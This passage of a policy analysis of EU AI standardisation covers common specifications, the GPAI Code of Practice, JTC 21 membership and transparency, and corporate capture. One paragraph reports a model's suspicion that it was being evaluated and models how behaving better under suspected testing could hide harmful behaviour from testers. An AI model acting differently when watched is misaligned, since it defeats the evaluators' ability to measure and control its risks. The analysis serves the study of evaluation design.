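The Commission has said it had no plan to use common specifications for AI, and standards bodies would agree with that choice. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, published by the Spanish standards body UNE, argues that the necessary expertise sits in CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and that any equally expert and open system would duplicate theirs. It favours spending the money on preparatory research for standards instead. UNE has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the AI standards are late even though the Commission has already given CEN-CENELEC several grants for them. But the point about expertise is a good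 one, because a Commission team writing an accuracy test would probably have to recruit some of the people now drafting one for JTC 21.

Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that common specifications should be used only in well-defined exceptional cases. It also finds a copyright question unresolved. Standards bodies own and sell their texts, so the Commission may need permission to reprint a test method from a standard in a legal act that is free to read.

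A separate legislative package, Omnibus IV, changes the rules on common specifications in six product laws. The title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the laws it amends, which include the machinery regulation but not the AI Act. The high-risk requirements for AI in machinery will become part of the machinery regulation, so the maker of an AI-controlled saw could face different rules on common specifications from a company selling exam-scoring software.

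### Guidelines as a bridge

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until it had confirmed that providers had enough support, which could be standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The rules for Annex III uses therefore start on 2 December 2027, even if none of these documents contains a usable accuracy test.

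By the end of 2025 the Commission had issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system, on prohibited practices and on the duties of providers of general-purpose models. These help a company tell whether a rule applies to it, but they don't cover how to test a high-risk system. The Commission had also announced guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements in practice, and providers should check whether a final text exists before they design their tests. Spain's AESIA has also written practical guides.

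A guideline is the Commission's quickest instrument because no committee of member states has to approve it. It is also the weakest, since it gives no presumption of conformity and the Court of Justice may interpret the law differently. If the Commission recommended 85% recall for melanoma software in a guideline, many authorities would probably accept that figure, and the Commission would in effect have set a threshold without a vote. A guideline on procedure, such as advice to fix the threshold in writing before the test, would be easier to defend.

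### The provider's own solution

Without a harmonised standard or a common specification, a provider has to show for itself that its system meets the Act's requirements. The Act's documentation rules require it to describe in detail the solutions it has adopted and to list any other standards or technical specifications it has used. For example, a company whose system ranks job applicants could take its metrics from ISO/IEC 4213. This would help to show that its calculations reflect the state of the art, but not that the system's score is good enough.

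The provider must demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. For most Annex III uses, this will be the first time anyone outside the company examines the threshold. Authorities may also disagree. If the Dutch authority takes the recruitment software off the market because it misses too many suitable applicants, and another country's authority objects within three months, the Commission must decide whether the Dutch measure was justified. The first official view on an acceptable error rate for recruitment software could therefore come from a dispute over a single product.

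This route is much less suitable for common products than for new ones. Twenty companies selling similar recruitment software would each have to develop a test, and an authority would have to assess twenty different justifications. A careful provider would also compete with others that had chosen easier tests.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models are further from having a standard, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The Commission therefore could not adopt a common specification for them either, since Article 41 lets it write the rules itself only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed.

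Even without a harmonised standard, Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Since no harmonised standard supplies the protocols, most large providers rely on the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

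The code's Safety and Security chapter always covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider must evaluate the model for each risk using methods that are at least state of the art. These may include question sets, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Part of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can discover abilities nobody had thought to look for.

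The chapter also sets requirements for the quality of the evidence. An evaluation must measure what it claims to measure, be relevant to real conditions and be reproducible, much as in technical validation. Testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they use poor prompts or give it no tools. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The provider may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none.

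The code contains no passing score. The provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it is not, the provider may not go ahead and must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

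The company that wants to sell the model also sets the level at which its risk becomes unacceptable. Two companies with identical models could set their highest biological risk tier at different levels, one at "helps a beginner to produce a known pathogen" and the other at "helps an expert to design a new one". Testers could measure both capabilities, and the same model could reach the first limit while staying well below the second.

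The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who within a provider should handle decisions about thresholds. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. They must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the manager who owns a risk from the colleague who checks the work is common practice in other safety-critical industries, and it may well prevent careless decisions. However, the threshold is still not independent of the provider, because the provider's own management supervises all four responsibilities.

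The AI Office provides the outside review. Signatories must give it their safety framework, which contains the tiers and the reasons for them, and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing a model itself, requiring safeguards, restricting the model or imposing a fine. Providers can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts. As a single authority with access to the companies' reasoning, the AI Office can compare their tiers, which is harder for the many national authorities supervising high-risk systems. But it has no official limit to compare them with, and would have to argue in each case that a company's limit was inappropriate.

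### Whether a fixed score could work for these models

A fixed benchmark score would take this choice away from the provider. Its main weakness is that models change quickly. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it had reached 97.6% by September 2026, on a version Epoch AI had since revised. The two scores are therefore not exactly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain such a large rise.

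That took 14 months, while EN 18286 took about 21 months from project approval to publication. If a committee had started work in July 2025 at the same pace and set a limit of 50% on this benchmark, its standard would have appeared in April 2027, seven months after the best model had solved nearly everything. Mathematics is not itself a hazard, but a test of biological or hacking skills could become outdated in the same way.

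Whether an outdated number does any harm depends on its use. If a company could not release a model that scored above 50%, the standard would soon ban every leading model, including those with good safeguards. If a score above 50% instead triggered more thorough testing, every leading model would have to undergo that testing, which would cost money but leave no gap in protection. Fixed scores are therefore more promising as triggers for further testing than as limits on release.

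Tests of dangerous abilities also reverse the provider's incentive. The maker of melanoma software wants a high score, so an inspector has to watch for easy test cases, but the maker of a large language model wants a low score on a test of weapons knowledge and can get one by making little effort to draw out what the model knows. A standard would have to specify how much effort testers must make, including the tools and number of attempts they allow the model.

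The model's own behaviour may distort the result as well. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure alone does not show that the model behaved any better for that reason. If a model did, though, the effect on a score could be large. Let $a$ be the share of tests in which the model suspects an evaluation, $p_1$ its rate of harmful behaviour in those tests and $p_0$ its rate in the others. The tester then measures

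$$p=a\,p_1+(1-a)\,p_0$$

With $a=0.96$ and hypothetical rates of $p_1=0$ and $p_0=10\%$, the measured rate is 0.4%. The model would pass a limit of 1%, although it behaves harmfully in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test. Counting only the tests without suspicion would not help much, because 1,000 tests would include only 40 of them. Four of those 40 would have harmful results, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 23%. The tester would also have to assume that the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion.

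A standard for these models could usefully fix the procedure by specifying how much effort testers must make, how independent evaluators must be, how they treat suspected test awareness and how they report uncertainty. It could also describe unacceptable abilities in terms of what people can do with the model's help, because such a description stays relevant longer than a benchmark score. Someone would still have to turn the description into an up-to-date test far more often than every five years, the usual interval for reviewing a European standard.

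### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission now wants to change the system that has made the AI standards so late. It includes delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers to the single market, a list it calls the "Terrible Ten", as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the proposed replacement for Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012. Four of its changes would affect who decides on test methods:

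- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- Common specifications would become a "targeted fallback" under clearer rules.
- Companies could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions, and of interim documents while a full standard is in preparation.
- Other standards organisations could contribute where the work is urgent or highly specialised.

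The Commission would gain the most influence from the revision of Regulation 1025/2012. Today it can address requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies, the Commission could in future approach other bodies with expertise in a particular field. If JTC 21 made no progress on robustness, the Commission might turn to an engineering association such as the IEEE, provided it met the conditions. The association's members would then gain a say over the method. National standards bodies would lose some of their influence, because their weighted votes count only inside CEN and CENELEC.

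Interim documents could also change who has influence. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that the president of SMEunited, an association of small businesses, hopes that citing technical specifications would give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner. Such citations might help the statistician who wanted a Wilson interval in the accuracy standard, but they might also help a company with a weaker method. If the Commission cited two competing specifications with different tests, a provider could choose the one its product passes.

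Open-source advocates largely welcome the plan. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ points out that organisations without official recognition develop many of the most important IT standards. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, also considers the current system poorly suited to software. Both arguments apply to AI evaluation, where much of the expertise is in research groups and companies that have never worked with CEN.

CEN and CENELEC, the established standards bodies, are more critical. They support the aim of faster standards but believe that parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). The industry association Orgalim had already opposed any increase in the number of European standards organisations because it thought this would reduce industry's ability to contribute. The small-business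 groups in the EUbusiness report also warn of fragmentation if the Commission uses common specifications or the new organisations except as a last resort. They worry about the funding that pays their experts to attend committees. In December 2026, Small Business Standards and two allied associations were still calling for stronger representation of small firms.

Fragmentation is a danger for test methods, because two bodies could easily define accuracy differently. The Commission could avoid most of it by giving each subject to one organisation and refusing to cite conflicting tests. The worry about experts is harder to address, because a small company that can barely afford to send someone to JTC 21 will not be able to follow three other organisations as well, while a large technology company probably can.

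ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ agrees with the critics that common specifications should remain a last resort. It adds that Omnibus IV and the new proposal contain different procedures for adopting them, and wants the Commission to settle on one.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. They took almost 17 months to adopt the 2012 regulation after the Commission proposed it. At the same pace, the new one would become law in early 2028, after the high-risk rules for Annex III uses start to apply.

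## Who takes part in the drafting and what outsiders can see

The people now in JTC 21's working groups will probably choose the test methods for the first AI standards under the 2012 rules. Those rules call for broad participation, but an organisation can take part in drafting a standard without influencing it.

### Being admitted, being heard and having a vote

Suppose a Danish association of skin cancer patients wants the accuracy standard to require separate results for people with dark skin. Its expert must first be admitted to the working group, normally by Danish Standards. The expert then has to attend meetings for years and get the group to take the proposal seriously, which is much easier for someone who can turn it into a clause that testers could follow. The association will not get a vote, because only the national standards bodies vote.

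Microsoft and Google have no vote in JTC 21 either. But each national body settles its position in its own committee, so a company with subsidiaries in ten countries can try to join ten committees, while the patients' association can normally join only the Danish one.

Article 5 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social organisations. It lists the stages at which these groups should be able to take part, including proposing new work, joining technical discussions and commenting on drafts, but it does not list voting.

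| Group | Who admits it | Presence in JTC 21 | What helps or limits its voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | National standards bodies | Strong | Paid working time, product data and sometimes several experts per firm |
| Consultancies | National standards bodies | Strong | Experience with standards, but outsiders do not know their clients |
| Small firms | National standards bodies or Small Business Standards | Partly through their association | Few can spare an expert |
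| Public authorities | National standards bodies | Probably weak | They know what an inspector can check |
| Academics | National standards bodies | Some take part | Knowledge of the metrics, but no publications from confidential drafts |
| Annex III organisations | They appoint their own experts | All four follow the work | EU funding and a right to have sustained opposition recorded |
| Other non-profit groups | National standards bodies, or their own observer status | A few are active | Specialist knowledge, without guaranteed funding |

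The European Commission has strongly encouraged public authorities to join the drafting on several occasions, which suggests that too few have done so. Inspectors will have to enforce the AI Act against companies that rely on these standards, and they could warn the drafters about clauses that nobody can check.

### The four Annex III organisations

Under Annex III of the 2012 regulation, an organisation can receive EU money to represent a particular interest in standardisation only if it is non-profit and has a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states. Four organisations currently meet these conditions, and all have representatives following JTC 21. The funding figures in the table come from the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman and are yearly averages for all standardisation work, from toys to building materials.

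| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Convenes Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups and co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | Seems to monitor the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
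| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

An SBS representative leads Working Group 2, which produced EN 18286 and drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the meetings and so has some control over the agenda and pace, which can matter more than one expert's comments. ETUC, which leads the work on inclusiveness, receives the least EU money of the four. At €80,000 a year per employee, its grant would pay for fewer than five people to cover all European standards work that affects workers.

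None of the four Annex III organisations has fundamental rights as its main field. ANEC works on discrimination as it affects consumers, and ETUC as it affects workers. Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, probably knows more about discrimination law than any of them. Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit are all active in JTC 21, but none of them has Annex III status. For a standard on bias, the EU therefore guarantees funding to an environmental organisation that hardly takes part, but not to the equality bodies. The Annex III categories date from 2012, when harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety.

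### Two counts of JTC 21's membership

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reported that companies and consultancies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission responds by citing the committee's own questionnaire, in which more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
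|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Base | 143 members | Participants in the working groups who answered |
| Who classified the members | The campaigners | The respondents themselves |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 9% from civil society | More than half from the four other groups together |

Euronews reports that the campaigners counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. By their count, almost a quarter of the business representatives worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society's 9% is about 13 people.

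The weakness of this count is how it classifies experts. JTC 21's list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so outsiders have to find the employers by other means and may get some wrong or miss a recent change of job. They also have to decide how to classify a professor who runs a consultancy. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns on this issue, which is a reason to check its categories carefully but not to dismiss the numbers.

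The questionnaire avoids some of these difficulties because the experts presumably know who pays them, and the Inclusiveness task group, which ran it, had access to the committee's members. But the European Commission reports the result without saying how many people answered, what the response rate was or how large each group was. It acknowledges that it has no official statistics of its own. "More than half" could describe a committee with many civil society experts, or one with hardly any and many independents.

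Both counts can be true. In the campaigners' count, 65 of the 143 members came from neither companies nor consultancies. If all 65 fell into the questionnaire's four groups and just seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as "independent", those groups would have a majority, with 72 of 143 members. If all 24 consultants did so, the share would be 62%. A self-employed consultant might honestly describe himself that way even if all his clients were technology companies.

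A low or uneven response could also explain the difference. Suppose, for example, that 110 of a committee's 200 experts came from companies and consultancies. If 40% of them and 60% of the others answered a questionnaire, 44 business experts and 54 others would reply, so business experts would be a minority of respondents. People who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The membership may also have changed between the two counts. According to ETUC, about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, so the figure of 143 does not necessarily apply to every stage.

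The campaigners' figures are more useful than the questionnaire for judging the role of business because they give numbers and count consultants separately. The questionnaire could be the better source if the committee published its tables. According to ETUC, it also covered experience in standardisation, familiarity with fundamental rights and the time people commit. That time may well matter more than the number of experts. If 45 company experts each work ten hours a week on the drafts and 55 others each work three, the companies have a minority of the seats but supply 73% of the hours.

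The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because drafting requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good argument for including many engineers, but a weaker one for letting industry decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable, since patients affected by the errors have as much to contribute to that decision as the companies selling the product.

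### What keeps civil society out

In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Galvagna (2023) argued that EU policymakers appear to rely on standards for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, although the standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. Civil society groups could supply some of that expertise, but the way standards bodies work makes it hard for these groups to take part.

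In its 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation, the European Commission identified the main obstacles: the length of the process, the expense of participating, many groups' lack of knowledge of standardisation, and the way the European and national bodies govern themselves.

Participation takes a lot of time. Reading the 400 or more reconsideration requests on the risk management draft, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours, or more than eight working days, before any discussion. An expert who wanted to follow the plenary and the work on datasets and quality management that winter could have spent 12 days in meetings in Copenhagen, Delft and London. A large company can make this part of an engineer's job, but a small charity may have to take its only policy officer off all other work.

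Experts also need to understand both statistics and discrimination law, and few people do. A patient advocate without statistical training may not notice that a clause lets providers test on only 20 people, and an engineer may not realise that an apparently neutral rule can disadvantage women. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law might appear to be "a new challenge" for standardisation.

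The Annex III organisations can speak in JTC 21 without joining a national body, but the national bodies make the decisions. According to the Commission, these organisations find that fragmented participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe. For example, if ANEC persuades a working group to adopt a clause, it still needs national consumer groups to defend the clause in enough countries. Where no consumer group sits on the national committee, companies may be the only ones arguing about the clause.

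JTC 21 has tried harder than most committees to deal with this. In January 2023 it created the Inclusiveness task group, which SBS and ETUC had proposed. The group meets monthly, and its active members include the Commission and a few companies. Its newsletter, which CEN and CENELEC say has about 500 subscribers, has become one of the best public sources on the drafts. On 1 December 2025 the two bodies held a webinar to teach the Annex III organisations how Annex Z works, and the French standards body AFNOR was using EU money to develop training for current and future JTC 21 members. The Commission has also funded projects to help civil society and small firms take part.

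These measures probably help people who have already decided to join. They do less for a group that cannot spare anyone, because training adds to the time participation takes. Paying experts for the time they spend drafting would help most, including experts from organisations that do not qualify under Annex III. The task group drew up its own proposals after the questionnaire, but CEN and CENELEC keep the proposals and the results on an internal platform, so the groups that might benefit can read them only if they are already members.

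Other organisations want changes to the law. The German workplace safety body KAN (2025) argued that participation should be free of charge. It also welcomed several ideas the Commission was then considering, including guaranteed minimum participation by societal groups in committees with EU funding, and stronger voting rights for those groups.

The four Annex III organisations could change the outcome of a close decision if each had one vote in CEN alongside the 29 national bodies from the European Economic Area. A standard with 18 countries in favour and 11 against now has the support of 62% of the members, above the required 55%. If all four organisations opposed it, the share would fall to 54.5% and the standard would fail. CEN's second condition depends on population, so the organisations could affect it only if they were given an artificial weight. National bodies could also object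 that their delegations are supposed to represent consumers and workers. That objection would be more persuasive if every national committee represented them well.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the more radical proposal to forbid the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights in support of EU law. Charities would then no longer have to defend those rights in technical committees. But someone would still have to decide how to measure bias in recruitment software, and a standard that only required providers to respect fundamental rights would give them no usable test. The proposal therefore works only if legislators or the Commission make that decision themselves, as the Commission could in a common specification.

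### Which documents outsiders can see

Most of the documents that would show how a test method got into a draft are confidential.

| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Drafts in the working groups | Organisations cooperating in the work |
| Agendas and minutes | Participants |
| List of JTC 21's members | Users of the internal platform, without the experts' employers |
| Draft at the enquiry | Anyone in a member country, through the national standards body |
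| Published standard before citation | Buyers |
| Standard after citation | Anyone who requests access from the Commission |
| Procedural rules of CEN and CENELEC | Everyone |

Under the CEN-CENELEC procedural rules, working documents should not leave the organisations cooperating in the work. Under a separate code of conduct, experts should not reveal who said something in a meeting, or the speaker's employer, without prior consent, unless the official minutes already contain the information. An expert who hears a software company argue against separate results for dark-skinned patients may use the argument elsewhere but may not name the company.

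The Commission cited personal data and copyright when it withheld minutes from Corporate Europe Observatory. Copyright matters because experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, and the members of both organisations earn money by selling standards. If anyone could download a nearly finished draft, fewer people might buy the final text.

Copyright is quite a strong reason for keeping drafts confidential, but it hardly applies to affiliations, because it protects the wording of a clause and not the fact that four Microsoft employees belong to a committee. Personal data protection is a better objection to publishing a list of names, but JTC 21 could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of experts from each organisation. Engineers may more readily admit a weakness in their own product, or give up a bad argument, if their competitors cannot read the minutes.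 This may be the best reason for keeping some minutes confidential, though the Commission does not emphasise it. The committee could still publish the main options it considered and why it chose one, without attributing them to anyone.

CEN and CENELEC point out that they do more to inform the public about their AI work than is usual in other fields. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group as well as the newsletter. From these, the public can get a good idea of what the committee is working on, but not of who proposed a particular threshold or which alternatives it rejected.

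EU law gives people a right to request documents from the Commission. On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used this right to ask for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

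Five officials from the AI Office's regulation unit, and a few others, can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents. The Commission evidently does not think that being able to read a document there counts as holding it. If that is right, the standards bodies can keep papers outside the EU's access rules by storing them on their own platform and letting officials read them there. A court might well disagree, since officials can open the documents whenever they need them.

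### The right to read cited standards

The Court of Justice has gone much further in opening up finished standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing products for nickel. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as quoted by Euronews.

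The Court's reasoning builds on *James Elliott*, where it treated cited standards as part of EU law. Under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. EU access rules let the Commission withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless a stronger public interest requires disclosure. The Court held that free access to the law is such an interest.

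Under the judgment, a patient whose melanoma was missed by AI software can ask to read a cited accuracy standard and find out which threshold the software had to meet. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, so the judgment gives people a right to read them but not to republish or sell them.

As the Commission interprets the judgment, it gave critics no right to read EN 18286 in the eleven weeks between its publication and its citation, although the content was already final. Anyone who wanted to persuade the Commission to refuse or restrict the citation would have had to buy the standard. The same could happen with an accuracy standard that sets a low threshold, and the public would get free access only after the threshold had taken legal effect.

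The European Commission reads the judgment as giving no right of access to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, since only cited standards are part of EU law. That is a fair reading, but the Commission then concludes that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That conclusion requires more argument, since a public interest can be strong enough to justify disclosing a document that is not law. On fundamental rights, the Commission refers to the public enquiry and to the formal objections that governments and Parliament can make after citation. These procedures allow challenges to a clause but don't reveal who wanted it or what the committee knew about its effects.

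### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the public could see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests in the committee.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions about supervision, transparency and participation. She also asked to inspect six sets of documents, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. She was particularly concerned that the Commission had told the campaigners it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, which she found difficult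 to reconcile with recent case law.

In April 2026, Anjinho asked for a meeting because she thought the Commission's reply of February 2026 left important issues about openness unresolved. She noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court of Justice had taken no position on whether the public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring the standards bodies to be more open.

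### Why the Commission rejects its expert-group rules

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wanted standardisation to have rules similar to those for the expert groups that the Commission sets up to advise it on new laws or policy. Those rules cover conflicts of interest, the composition of the groups and the publication of documents.

The European Commission considers the rules for its own expert groups unsuitable for JTC 21. Those groups help to prepare legislation and policy, whereas JTC 21 drafts technical standards within CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that decide their own structure and procedures. Experts in the Commission's groups must also declare no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied this rule, anyone working for a provider of AI systems would have to leave, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it badly needs. Before JTC 21 could publish its documents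 and the names of its members, someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The argument about conflicts of interest is a convincing reason not to copy that one rule, since a committee without people who build AI systems would probably write worse tests. But experts can disclose their interests without being excluded. The Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups already distinguish between people who serve in a personal capacity, who must be independent, and people or organisations that openly represent an interest. The comparison is awkward because JTC 21's experts formally serve in a personal capacity, but a rule could still require them to declare their employer and, for consultants, the clients for whom they attend. The company's engineer could stay, and everyone could judge the engineer's arguments knowing who the employer is.

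CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards, and this business model is a reason to protect drafts. But it is hard to see how publishing a list of participating organisations could reduce sales. The Commission's point about private organisations is stronger, because it cannot simply rewrite their internal rules. It still has some influence over them, because it requests harmonised standards, pays part of the cost and decides whether to cite the results.

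### The decision of November 2026

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In the summary of her decision, she accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and is working to improve civil society's participation. But she stresses that transparency is important in designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and encourages the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent.

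The summary mentions "a series of suggestions" for enhancing transparency but does not list them. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline includes the request for more transparency but omits the finding in the Commission's favour.

The finding concerns the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman has no jurisdiction over CEN and CENELEC, because they are private organisations, so she did not rule on whether JTC 21 itself is open or balanced enough. She also cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore did not get the disclosure it wanted, but it can cite the decision's official recommendation the next time it asks.

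The current standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and societal groups to take part. If the Commission extends or replaces the request when it expires in February 2027, it could ask for a public version of those reports that includes the number of experts from each type of organisation and the reasons for the main choices of metrics and thresholds. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but refusing in order to keep participant numbers private would mean turning down work they have spent more than three years on.

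## Whether companies have captured the process

The accusation behind the complaint is that large technology companies have captured the drafting of AI standards. Capture means systematically bending a rule-making process towards the interests of the companies it should regulate. The Ombudsman's decision did not settle this accusation, because she examined how the Commission behaved.

### What would count as capture

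Companies win some arguments in any committee they belong to, and a win is not always a sign of capture. Suppose a software company's engineer persuades JTC 21 to drop a rule that the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval must reach 90% in every group of 20 patients. The company benefits, but the engineer's argument is correct, because no system could pass with so few cases. A patients' association might also accept a threshold of 85% instead of 90% as an ordinary compromise, in return for companies reporting results separately for patients with dark skin. Even a committee made up mostly of company engineers could write a strict test.

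Three tests help to tell these cases apart from capture.

| Test | Question | What a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Do companies dominate the room? | They had the opportunity to bend the rule |
| Text | Do their proposals survive in the standard? | They had influence |
| Outcome | Does the finished rule depart from its public purpose? | The public lost something |

Companies' participation is the easiest thing to show, but it is the weakest evidence of capture. Showing that the outcome was bad is much harder, and it still isn't enough, because committees also make mistakes, such as the faulty formula in the computer vision draft. Proving capture fully requires showing that companies took part, that their wording survived, and that this wording made the rule worse for the public, but not that anyone intended harm.

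### The argument and its weak points

Critics of JTC 21 make an argument with four premises:

1. Drafting takes expertise and unpaid time that mainly companies can supply.
2. The people who draft a standard shape its text.
3. Companies' interests differ from the public's.
4. Later checks do not correct the result.

If all four are true, the standards will tend to favour companies at the public's expense.

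The premise about time and expertise has the best support. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find time and money. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an officer on one national AI committee who said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. There are exceptions, such as the small-business representative who leads Working Group 2, and civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they do make a difference in the working groups.

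Early contributions also shape the text of a standard. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit an existing internal policy. If the group builds on that policy, the company will find the standard easy to follow, and everyone else has to argue for changes to the wording.

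The main argument against capture is that the national standards bodies vote on the result. They rejected the first draft of EN 18286 even though the working group had agreed on it unanimously. But companies are also well represented in the national committees that decide those votes. Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of the French committee as industry and 4% as civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The vote can therefore block a draft that lacks support outside the working group, but it gives less protection against an industry with members at both levels.

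Companies' interests differ because they compete with one another. Dyson spent years in court over a test that suited its rivals. A company whose melanoma software finds 95% of cancers might welcome a threshold of 93% if its main competitor only reaches 91%. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems also have reason to want tests that expose bad products. But competitors agree on avoiding rules that cost all of them money, such as a duty to collect thousands of new test images or to pay an outside laboratory. An expert active in both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee on AI told the campaigners that industry lobbying is why the international standards often contain only recommendations. Rivalry therefore does little to prevent a standard that is too easy for all companies, although it helps to prevent one that favours a single company.

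The claim that later checks fail is the weakest of the four premises. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and withheld the presumption of conformity from radio equipment without passwords. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study based on documents, observation and ten interviews, finds that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, including by actively participating in working group discussions about fundamental rights.

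These checks work better on faults that an official can see in the text than on a clause about test data that looks harmless until someone applies it. The provider usually applies it, since most providers assess their own systems. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns that combining harmonised standards with internal assessment could shift regulatory power to private actors.

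### How to bend a test and keep the threshold

A company can seek an easier test without asking for a lower pass mark, which officials and journalists would probably notice. Suppose a standard requires melanoma software to find at least 90% of cancers, and an imaginary product finds 97% of late melanomas but only 70% of early ones. There are at least four ways to help it pass.

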